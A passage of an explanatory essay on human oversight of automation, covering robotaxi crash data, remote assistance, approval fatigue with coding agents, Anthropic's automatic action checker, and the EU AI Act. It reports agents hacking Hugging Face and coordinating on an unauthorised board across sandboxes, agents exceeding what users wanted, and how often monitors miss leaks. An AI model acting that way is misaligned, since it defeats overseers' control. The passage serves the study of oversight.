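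Proof that one machine is reliable also does not carry over to another with the same label. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested an open-source Level 4 system in simulation and on a test track. The system had 6 of the 14 driving competencies they tested for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver.

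### The record of driverless cars

Around 2013, Google let some employees use its self-driving prototypes on motorways, provided they kept watching the road. Cameras in the cars recorded people using their phones, putting on make-up and napping. Google gave up on a car that would need its driver in an emergency and concentrated on one that could drive without a human, a project that became Waymo.

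In 2022 Mercedes-Benz began selling Drive Pilot in Germany, a Level 3 system that at first worked only in motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h. Because the driver does not have to watch for failures, the manufacturer must show that the car drives well in the conditions it was designed for and that it detects when it is reaching its limits in time for the driver to take over.

Waymo now has by far the most evidence about driving with nobody at the wheel. Its main peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), compares its crashes over 56.7 million miles with crashes that human drivers reported to the police. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, the study found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer crashes at intersections.

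Waymo has since published figures for 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Its cars were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers. Crashes with serious injuries or deaths were 95% lower, with about 3 crashes instead of the 58 expected from the benchmark. Waymo adjusted the benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raised the benchmark for injuries because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 and the reduction would still be about 74%.

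A company's figures about its own product need an outside check. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) provide one in *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. They read the reports that operators of driverless cars must file with the government and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each incident. By that measure, Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68% less often per mile than human drivers in the same areas. The paper is a preprint, and the judgement about calling the police is subjective, though at least two of the three researchers had to agree on every case.

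The 68% figure is based on 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, and it varies by city. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports a crash rate 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

Critics have asked whether Waymo's safety record comes from its automated driving or from equipment such as emergency brakes. Infobae reports the objection that the human fleet includes old cars without modern equipment. An insurance study of 25.3 million Waymo miles partly answers this objection. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the study as finding that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than the overall driving population and 90% fewer than people driving the latest generation of cars. Better equipment in new cars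 therefore explains little of the difference.

Empty cars explain more of the gap in injuries, because a driverless taxi on its way to a customer has nobody inside to injure. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that the car was empty in 52% of crashes involving driverless vehicles from several companies. Among the more severe crashes, somebody was hurt in 28% of those with driverless cars and 66% of those with human drivers. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, the driverless figure rose to 44%. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the gap in injuries per crash. They cannot explain why Waymo has fewer crashes, or why it reports 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians.

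A person behind the wheel might not have prevented many of the remaining crashes. Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. Across all companies, Jang estimates that in the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit. A watcher can do little to stop an inattentive driver from hitting the car from behind, unless the car had braked for no good reason.

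These comparisons are between a machine and human drivers, but removing the watcher also requires comparing Waymo's cars without a watcher to the same cars with one. Waymo's supervised cars had 25 crashes in the IIHS study, but Teoh and colleagues could not calculate their crash rate because the company's published mileage covers only driverless operation.

The figures also do not show how Waymo's cars compare with human drivers on deaths. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that the company has not driven enough to report fatal crashes separately. Even with no deaths, 271.3 million miles would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. The miles also come from many software versions on city streets, whereas the death rate Kalra and Paddock used covers every kind of road.

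According to Infobae, Koopman thinks dashboards of aggregate figures can serve as publicity and play down unusual failures, traffic jams and minor incidents. Aggregates are still the right evidence for whether fewer people get hurt. But a regulator deciding whether to let the cars drive past schools needs to know how they behave there, and a national average could hide a problem. The NTSB has opened an investigation into a Waymo car that struck a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries.

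### What remote staff still do

A car with nobody at the wheel may still depend on people elsewhere. In *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, Koopman writes that robotaxis frequently contact remote staff. He distinguishes six jobs that people do for such machines, on site or remotely: operating the vehicle, supervising it, making decisions for it, responding to incidents, standing by, and maintaining it.

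The important difference here is that a supervisor must notice problems unprompted, while a decision-maker can wait until the car refers a question, such as whether a traffic light is red or whether a stopped vehicle is a school bus. The decision-maker doesn't have to keep a long watch for a rare failure. However, like any referral based on confidence, this arrangement does not catch confident errors, so a car that classifies the school bus as a delivery van with high confidence will not refer the question.

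Koopman argues that the remote "assistants" who answer a robotaxi's questions have some responsibility for safety, although robotaxi companies maintain that they have none because the car remains in charge. He sees no point in asking an assistant a question unless the answer can change what the car does. An assistant whose answer does so has made part of the driving decision and can cause a crash by getting it wrong. His argument means that companies should design the assistant's job as carefully as any other safety task, with a clear enough picture and enough time to answer. It does not make the assistant a driver, since somebody who answers one question about a traffic light cannot be responsible for a cyclist who wasn't part of the question.

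Help could come too late when many cars need it at once. Suppose 50 assistants serve 800 cars in a city and each question takes 30 seconds. On a normal day, a car hardly waits. If a power cut puts out the traffic lights and every car asks at once, the last one gets its answer after eight minutes. These numbers are invented, but any company that staffs for ordinary days will have too few people on the days Koopman and Widen worry about. The cars have to be able to wait safely without blocking a junction or a fire engine.

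Incident response is harder to reduce to a question and an answer. After a crash, someone may have to check whether a person is trapped under the car before it moves, and the cameras may be damaged. Koopman considers this job potentially more critical than the others, because responders become involved only when the automation has failed to handle a situation.

### The people who fill the gaps

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, think engineers misjudge people from the start by comparing them with machines, which makes people look slow, inconsistent and unreliable. But designers can never fully know the conditions in which people will use a system, so the work people do always differs from the work the designers imagined. People make up for the difference by adjusting what they do. In Hollnagel and Dekker's view, this variability, which engineers try to remove,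 keeps most systems running.

Cook and Woods studied operating theatres where hospitals had introduced new equipment to monitor patients during heart surgery. Staff found that they could not follow rapid changes in blood pressure on the equipment as supplied, so before each operation they went through an elaborate routine of plugging in cables, labelling channels and rearranging windows. They came to call the result the "normal" screen. An administrator would have seen a working monitor and might never have known about this preparation.

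Accident statistics make this contribution hard to see, because investigators write reports about mistakes but usually have nothing to investigate when somebody notices a problem and deals with it. Suppose a system's operators cause 5 accidents per million hours and prevent another 50. A machine that makes none of their mistakes but can handle only 80% of those 50 situations will have 10 accidents per million hours, although a reader of the accident reports alone would have expected none.

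The Boeing 737 MAX shows how much can depend on such a rescue. Hollnagel and Dekker point out that pilots were unprepared for the software that pushed the aircraft's nose down because they did not know about it. The day before the first of the two fatal crashes, another crew met the same fault in the same aircraft, switched off the motor that was moving the tail stabiliser, and flew on to Jakarta. No designer had planned for that crew to diagnose a hidden program in flight, and a system without people would have had no one to attempt it.

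This example is a serious argument against removing people, but a weaker one for keeping them as watchers. The theatre staff knew what the surgeons needed because they took part in the work, handling the equipment before every operation. Someone who sits beside a machine for months without touching it has much less chance to learn where the gaps are. The example supports giving people a real share of the task.

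Hidden rescues do not distort a comparison of crashes per mile. When a driver swerves round a ladder on the road, no one records it, but the avoided crash keeps the human crash rate lower. Waymo's cars had fewer crashes than human drivers, whose rate already reflected their improvising. However, such a study cannot include situations that did not arise, such as an earthquake or the evacuation of a city. Improvising matters most in these situations, which contribute hardly any miles to the average even when they do occur.

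How much time the person has also matters. The crew that reached Jakarta had time to try one thing after another, and a remote responder has time to think about a taxi stuck at a roadblock. A driver with three seconds before a collision doesn't have that time, however resourceful they are. So the strongest reason for keeping people available applies when the machine can hold a safe state until they understand the problem. In that case, they can wait for an alert instead of watching the machine.

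A rescue can even leave the next user in more danger. The aircraft that the first crew saved went back into service with the fault unrepaired, and the next day everyone on board died. The rescue would have protected them only if the airline had understood the fault the crew had dealt with and grounded the plane.

Before removing people, an operator should therefore find out what those people do, including tasks missing from their job descriptions. Taxi drivers, for example, shut doors that passengers leave open. Koopman mentions that robotaxi companies may now have to send a gig worker to do this.

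## Supervising AI agents that act and write code

Programmers usually have to supervise the AI agents they work with, whereas passengers in a driverless taxi do not have to supervise the car. An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, such as searching and editing files and running commands on the programmer's computer.

The programmer may have to approve commands before the agent runs them. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, required approval by default for every file change and system command, according to the AI company's announcement *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). While the agent works, the programmer can follow a record of its steps. Afterwards, somebody reviews the result, usually as a pull request (a proposed change to the shared code).

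The record of an agent's work can itself be too long to follow. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes 6,390 records of agents attempting cybersecurity exercises. Many are more than 10,000 words long and take about 40 minutes each to read. The models were all released before June 2025. When an agent works overnight, a person who is asleep can only review the results afterward. A customer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three pull requests when it finished at 5 a.m.

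### More code than people can review

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output of pull requests. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. It had labelled about 90% of those pull requests as AI-written.

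The table applies the reported percentages to a starting volume of 100 pull requests:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Reviewed by no person | 11 | 99 |
| Reviewed by an automatic tool | 19 | 260 |

People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but the number that nobody reviewed still rose ninefold. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61. The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled, as one would expect if reviewers had run out of time. Some of those who approved without comment may still have read every line and found nothing wrong.

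The code did not obviously get worse. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature after an AI-written change. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures miss defects that nobody has found yet and code that will be hard to maintain. Much of the earlier human review may also have caught little. The study covers one company with generous AI budgets, and it measured how much people reviewed, not how many errors they caught.

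*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found a similar trend in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Compared with early 2024, before coding agents were common, reviewers in mid-2026 wrote 36% as many comments per changed line on pull requests with detectable AI use, and 46% as many on other pull requests. This is only suggestive, because AI tools may simply write longer code that needs fewer comments per line.

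Agents can also produce a great deal of text for one another. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, gives the period as July 7 to 13 in his summary. That is about 10,000 items a day, which would take 21 people working eight-hour days to read at one item a minute each.

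The incident shows how much agents can write in a week, and that supervisors have to know a channel exists before they can monitor it. It does not show that human reviewers read those messages and missed the danger. Researchers have long expected AI output to become too difficult for people to judge. Bodkin and colleagues argue that well before then, there could be too much of it for people to check, even if they could still judge each piece.

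### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve one harmless command after another tend to stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. The company's later article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%.

A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. If 97% of the commands are fine, a perfectly attentive user will approve 97% of them. Other figures in the later article are more informative. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, so they do object when shown a whole proposal, although some of those rejections were probably about taste, not safety. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts switched off.

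To test whether people notice a dangerous command, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous one. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not what for. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers worked in a practice environment, where destroying a file did no harm, and they might have been more careful with their own code. Those who got through 50 prompts may also have clicked quickly from the start, which would exaggerate the decline. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, since it wants customers to leave its agents running for longer. Still, people would have to refuse several times as often in real work for these prompts to be a dependable safeguard.

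### Moving routine approvals to an automatic check

Anthropic's alternative to the prompts is auto mode, in which a second AI model decides whether the agent's actions may go ahead. In August 2026 it became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans. As Anthropic describes it, an action goes through these steps:

1. Actions that only read or search go ahead, as do those the user has specifically allowed.
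2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the user can review them later in the project's version history.
3. A fast filter examines everything else, including system commands and web requests, and errs on the side of blocking.
4. If the filter objects, the model examines the action again, this time reasoning through it before it decides.
5. If the answer is still no, the agent has to look for a safer way. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system asks the user.

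In Anthropic's tests, the full check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents. It let through 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Because there were only 52 real cases, the true rate for such cases could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

If 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous, then at those rates the check stops about eight of them, lets two through, and also blocks about 40 harmless actions. Most of its refusals are therefore mistakes, but after a mistaken refusal the agent usually just has to try again. If each refusal interrupted the user instead, users would soon learn to ignore them.

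The check blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment with testers. The testers had refused only six of the 116 it missed. Requiring both to approve each command would therefore have blocked 943, so these testers would have added almost nothing as a second safeguard.

The testers missed about eight times as many dangerous commands as the check did. If auto mode leads people to give their agents eight times as much work, and the agents attempt dangerous actions at the same rate, just as many will get through as before. Firms should count harmful actions per week as well as per command. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm the user had not asked for. But users chose their own mode, and a model graded the harm.

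When the check fails, it has usually detected the danger but was wrong about what the user had agreed to. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" a pull request has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the history of the code. Only the user knows what they meant, so it makes sense to ask them at this point. Anthropic also concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who examines every command, and advises against using it to replace careful human review of critical infrastructure.

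### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents weakens the attention, judgement and skill that supervision needs. Users must check the agent while trying to finish a job. Developers may also train agents on users' approvals. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour plans that are easy to skim, which users would then scrutinise even less. The paper describes this loop as a possibility but does not claim to have observed it.

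Anthropic's experiment supports the argument about attention, since testers refused fewer commands as they received more prompts. There is less evidence of lasting damage. Mitchell and her co-authors cite brain recordings that showed weaker connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay is not supervision and the recordings do not establish a permanent loss. A randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin, which Bodkin and colleagues cite, is more relevant. Developers who learned a new programming library with AI help understood it less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. Reviewers need those skills, although the experiment shows people failing to acquire them rather than experts losing them.

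The remedies in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* include:

- **Judgement first.** Users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, so that it cannot anchor them.
- **Batch review.** The agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents all the changes together.
- **Bounded permissions.** The developer fixes in advance what the agent may do without asking, and saves the prompts for decisions that need a person.
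- **Rotation.** People move between tasks, or between doing the same task with and without AI.
- **Unaided practice.** People regularly do the underlying work themselves, to keep the skills they need for judging it.

These proposals draw on research into older automation, decision aids and human attention, and the paper reports no trial of them with agents. Rotation and scheduled breaks have the advantage of not relying on tired people to notice their fatigue. Asking users to form their own opinion first is hard to combine with frequent prompts, because spending a minute on each of 100 commands takes an hour and forty minutes. This approach suits a few large decisions, so bounded permissions have to be in place before it is used. The paper also warns that people may dislike designs that make them rely less on the machine.

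Some people object that users will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and her co-authors reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions for the user to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for habits to settle. This is plausible, but people may still adapt to supervising simpler tasks. Another objection is that better explanations will solve the problem, but the researchers argue that a tired user has to read and judge the explanations too. Others expect well-aligned AI to make human oversight unnecessary. The researchers answer that nobody has demonstrated such alignment, and that training on human preferences cannot produce it if the people giving the feedback no longer look closely.

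The paper recommends that people assess agents while they run, because reviewing the output misses some errors. A harder problem is that agents do too much work for even a well-rested supervisor to assess most steps as they happen.

### Three months of checking an AI tutor

Better interfaces can make some of this work more bearable. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), volunteers had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found that frustrating and ineffective.

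A later study, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026), followed eight university tutors for three months as they did such work as part of their jobs. The tutors reviewed conversations between 159 statistics students and an AI learning assistant, and each had to give feedback on at least five conversations a week. They found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their feedback changed anything.

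In the ninth week the researchers changed the interface so that tutors could filter conversations, save them for later, share them with colleagues, send messages to students and receive comments on their own feedback. The researchers also revised the assistant's instructions once, based on what the tutors had written so far.

The tutors liked choosing which conversations to read, and sharing them gave some a sense of community. All but one reported a greater sense of mastery afterwards. But they still doubted that their feedback mattered, and Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface cannot give work an impact it does not have. People who can see their corrections change the system have a reason to keep making them. The study did not measure whether the tutors caught more of the assistant's mistakes, and its questionnaire results are weak evidence because it had only eight participants,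 all near the end of a busy semester.

### Three designs for one database change

Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that tried to restructure a live database. The following invented example shows how a system's design changes what its supervisor needs to know.

An online shop has 400,000 customer accounts and wants an agent to merge about 5,000 duplicates. The main danger is that it will merge the accounts of two different people, who could then see each other's orders.

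**Approval of each step.** The agent works on the live database, and each of its 60 commands takes effect as soon as a person approves it. To approve them properly, the person has to know what each command does, what state the database is in and how the steps fit together. The agent may set a faulty matching rule in command 12 and apply it in command 41, which looks like any other update and comes after the person has already clicked "yes" 40 times.

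A shop can have an agent merge accounts in a restricted environment and review the work once. The agent works on a copy of the database and has no password for the live one. When it has finished, a person checks that no orders have disappeared and looks at a random sample of the merged accounts. If a sample of 300 contains no mistakes, the person can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the merges are wrong, though that still allows almost 50 mistakes among 5,000 merges. The shop then runs the agent's program, unchanged, on the live data.

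This reviewer has to know what a correct merge looks like but does not have to understand the commands. Somebody also has to know that the change can be undone. Restoring Monday's backup on Thursday would lose three days of orders, so the shop should instead keep the old accounts and a list of the merges. The shop cannot recall an email to a customer, so the agent should not be able to send one.

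Restrictions take work to maintain. Anthropic notes that each new capability needs configuring and that a task requiring network access breaks the isolation. Restrictions can also fail. The OpenAI agents shared a message board even though they were running in separate restricted environments, called sandboxes, so the shop has to test the isolation.

**Automated tests and a signed specification.** Before the agent starts, a manager signs a specification with three rules. Two accounts may be merged only if the email address and date of birth match, no order may disappear, and no customer's balance may change except by adding the two balances together. Tests then check all 5,000 merges. The manager needs to know the customers and the business but does not have to read any code. But if nobody thought of twins who share a family email address, merging their accounts will pass every test.

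| Design | What the person must know | What can easily go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each step | The effect of every command and how they combine | The person approves a harmful step out of habit |
| Restricted environment, one review | What a good result looks like, and whether it can be undone | A rare error is missing from the sample, or the isolation fails |
| Tests and signed specification | What the shop wants, including unusual cases | The specification leaves out a case |

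The shop would do best to combine tests with a person's review of a sample. Tests can check every merge against the rules, while the person might notice that two merged records have different first names and could belong to twins. The shop then needs only one deliberate approval, before the program changes the live data, instead of 60 routine ones. For a small correction to a single record, approving the one command may be enough.

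### When one AI reviews another

The shop could also have a second AI system review the agent's program. The reviewer can read every line at any hour, and in Anthropic's experiment, the automatic check blocked dangerous commands at the same rate however long the session lasted. An AI reviewer can also pick out the ten lines that a person most needs to see. These are strong reasons to use one when the realistic alternative is a silent approval or no review at all.

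An automated reviewer's main weakness is that it may make the same mistakes as the agent, much as a runtime monitor can be misled by a camera it shares with the controller. If 30 of an agent's 100 errors come from a misunderstanding that the reviewer shares, the reviewer will miss all 30, and so will a second reviewer of the same kind.

Anthropic's check uses one Claude model to review the actions of another. To make the check more independent, Anthropic gives it the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, which could influence its judgment. Both models may still share mistakes they learned in training. Such shared mistakes could explain some of the gap between the check's results on real cases and on artificial leaks, although the real cases may have been more ambiguous. A model from another developer, or a plain comparison of order totals before and after,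 would have less in common with the agent.

Bodkin and colleagues argue that AI review cannot replace human understanding unless somebody proves that it is adequate. They propose that AI companies submit to "comprehension audits", in which independent experts choose a piece of finished work and question the people responsible at short notice. Without asking an AI, those people must explain the work's design, how the code behaves and why they made their choices. They do not have to explain the inner workings of a neural network, which nobody fully understands. If they fail, the company may not release anything that depends on the work until somebody understands it.

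Because the auditors take a sample, their work need not grow in step with the amount of code. If people could not explain a quarter of a company's projects, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one such project (1 − 0.75^17). If the share were 5%, the same chance would require 90 audits. No AI company has yet tried the scheme, and engineers might cram for an audit or resent it. But an audit tests whether anyone understands the work, which a record of approvals cannot show.

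## Laws that require human oversight, and who is blamed when it fails

Many laws now require a person to oversee an automated system, usually without specifying how to tell whether the oversight works. The European Union's AI Act has some of the most detailed requirements.

### What Article 14 demands

The Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants, assess creditworthiness or help run critical infrastructure. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as amended in July 2026, the provider (the company that develops a system) must design it so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. The people assigned to this must be able to:

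- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

The organisation that uses the system, called the deployer, also has duties. *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), from the German electrical engineering association VDE, explains that the deployer must appoint overseers with competence, training and authority.

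None of these requirements mentions how much time a person should have for each decision. An official who has to approve four hundred benefit decisions a day could have the training, the warning about automation bias and the override button, but little more than a minute for each case. Article 14 does require oversight to be "commensurate" with the risks, so a regulator could object to the workload, but would have to argue that it breaches this requirement. The duty to keep people aware of automation bias is also weak protection. The Volvo drivers knew from their instructions what the car could not handle, and more than a quarter of them still crashed.

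Article 14 could be read more strictly, as forbidding nominal supervision. On this reading, if nobody could effectively oversee a system, its provider has not designed it as the article requires and should not be allowed to sell it for a high-risk use. But overseers need these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", which gives providers room to argue about what is required, and the duties do not yet apply.

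Article 14 also bars deployers of systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The second person adds little protection against a lookalike who would fool them both. Lawmakers can also exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities if they consider the second check disproportionate, although a false match can do great harm in those settings.

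The duties for standalone high-risk systems start on December 2, 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts start on August 2, 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that legislators postponed the duties partly because technical standards were late, but set new dates that apply whether or not the standards are ready. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, though a separate rule covers systems meant for public authorities. A bank could therefore install a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and use it for years without having to comply with Article 14.

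### How a provider could show that oversight works

The Act sets no measure of how effective oversight is. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) calls it an open problem to define when oversight is effective, or when overseers understand a system's limits well enough.

According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the law will presume that a provider complies with its duties if it follows the relevant European standard, once the EU has published that standard in its Official Journal. The German standards body DIN published the draft standard on human oversight, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), in August 2026 and invited comments until October 7. The draft has sections on the time available to react, overload, testing for automation bias, and cases where people cannot technically intervene in real time. It groups oversight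 measures into continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and review afterwards. In the meantime, providers have guidance such as the *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency.

The draft's topics are closer to the research findings than Article 14's list is, because they include time and workload. But a test for automation bias protects people only if some results count as a failure. A provider could report how many planted errors its overseers miss, and a regulator could judge whether that number is acceptable for a recruitment tool or a power grid. If the final standard requires only a record that somebody ran a test, the official with four hundred decisions could still pass.

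### Green's argument against oversight requirements

Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies on government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some prohibit fully automated decisions, some require officials to keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies do harm because the promise of a human check makes a flawed system look acceptable. When the system goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error.

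A Wisconsin defendant objected that he could not examine how a commercial program had calculated his risk of reoffending. In 2016 the state's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult such scores as long as they did not determine the sentence and came with written warnings. The defendant still could not examine the calculation, and the safeguard depended on judges giving the score the right weight.

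Green would have the agency make its case before it adopts an algorithm:

1. It explains why an algorithm is suitable for this decision at all.
2. It provides evidence that the proposed human oversight works.
3. The public gets to review these justifications, and the agency may go ahead only if they win approval through a democratic process.

Under this rule, before its AI tool affected anyone's income, New Zealand's ACC would have had to show that its staff could recognise when the tool had wrongly flagged a claim.

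Green's claim about legitimacy is harder to test than his claim about ability, because nobody knows how many agencies would have given up their algorithms if they could not have promised a human check. Some might have used them with no check at all. The evidence on ability is also mixed, since people and AI together did better than either alone in experiments where the person was the better judge. This is a reason to test each arrangement, as Green proposes. A stronger objection to his proposal is that officials who decide without an algorithm never have to pass such a test. If approval takes two years, they keep making their usual mistakes in the meantime, so the review should count those errors too.

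### Regulating the person and the machine together

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price describe the "MABA-MABA trap", named after the formula that Dekker and Woods mocked. Lawmakers fall into it when they add a person to make up for a machine's weaknesses but overlook the new problems that the combination creates. Crootof and colleagues take no side on whether people or machines should decide, partly, they say, because they generally can't agree with each other.

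They want lawmakers to regulate the whole system, including the technology, the people and the organisation around them. They say regulators have done this successfully for railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. In American nuclear plants, for example, the regulator reviews the design of the control room, licenses the operators and limits their working hours. A similar law for benefit decisions could cap the official's caseload and specify what the screen must show, rather than only require that an official be involved. This approach is compatible with Green's, which determines whether an agency may use the system at all.

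In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) make a constructive case for oversight while accepting that it fails easily, is sometimes impossible, and can create an illusion of control. They judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so a qualified overseer who is present but prevents no harm is not effective. Oversight can reduce harm in three ways, each more demanding than the last: a person takes over when the machine reaches its limits, a person detects the machine's errors, or the two together outperform either alone.

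The framework also divides oversight into several layers. In a hospital that uses AI to find brain haemorrhages on CT scans, a radiologist corrects the reports on individual patients. A system designer looks for a decline in the AI's performance across many patients and retrains it if necessary, and a compliance officer can order the retraining.

An example with invented numbers shows the value of the second layer. If the AI's detection rate fell from 95% to 90%, a radiologist who sees two haemorrhages a week would expect less than one miss a month both before and after the decline, and could hardly notice the change. Someone who compares 400 confirmed cases, with no patient waiting, would expect 20 misses before the decline and 40 after it, a difference too large to attribute to chance. However, Gaube and colleagues offer a framework and do not report a trial of it, and the radiologist in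 the first layer still has the usual limits on attention. Adding layers may also lead people in each one to assume that someone in another has checked.

### The moral crumple zone

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The term compares that person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, because taking the blame protects the system and the company behind it. After the crash in Tempe, prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime, while the car's operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Chiodo and colleagues warn that a faulty system may stay in use because somebody else takes responsibility for its failures.

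Making drivers liable as supervisors can weaken a manufacturer's incentive to make its cars safer. Suppose its cars cause 100 crashes a year, each doing $10 million of damage. If the manufacturer pays for all the damage, it gains from any repair that costs less than $10 million per crash prevented. If drivers are supposed to supervise and courts assign them two-thirds of the liability, preventing a crash saves the manufacturer only $3.3 million, so it would turn down a $5 million repair that prevents a $10 million crash. Shifting liability to drivers would also save the manufacturer $667 million a year, even if their supervision prevented no crashes.

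The person nearest to the failure can be at fault too. 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how the driver of a Tesla on Autopilot bent down to pick up his phone in April 2019. The car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025, a Miami jury found Tesla 33% responsible, which made its share of the compensation about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

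Tesla's share implies total compensation of about $130 million. Tesla would therefore pay nearly twice that amount, even though the jury held it responsible for only a third. Without the punitive damages, its incentive to prevent such crashes would be similar to the one in the example.

Tesla has asked a federal appeals court to throw out the verdict. It blames the driver's recklessness and denies that a defect caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The plaintiffs answer that Tesla misled the driver about Autopilot's safety and that defects contributed to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Both accounts could be partly true, because a driver can be reckless in a way the manufacturer should have expected.

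The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia argue that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability encourages safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). The lawyers have a financial interest, but the example supports them to the extent that a company neglects repairs when others pay for the damage. Still, damages well above the harm could keep a useful system off the market.

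Regulators have also criticised Tesla. When NHTSA closed an investigation of Autopilot in April 2024, it concluded that the system did too little to keep drivers engaged, given how much it let them do, and that this had led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes. In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's use of the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" was misleading.

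### The Level 2 loophole

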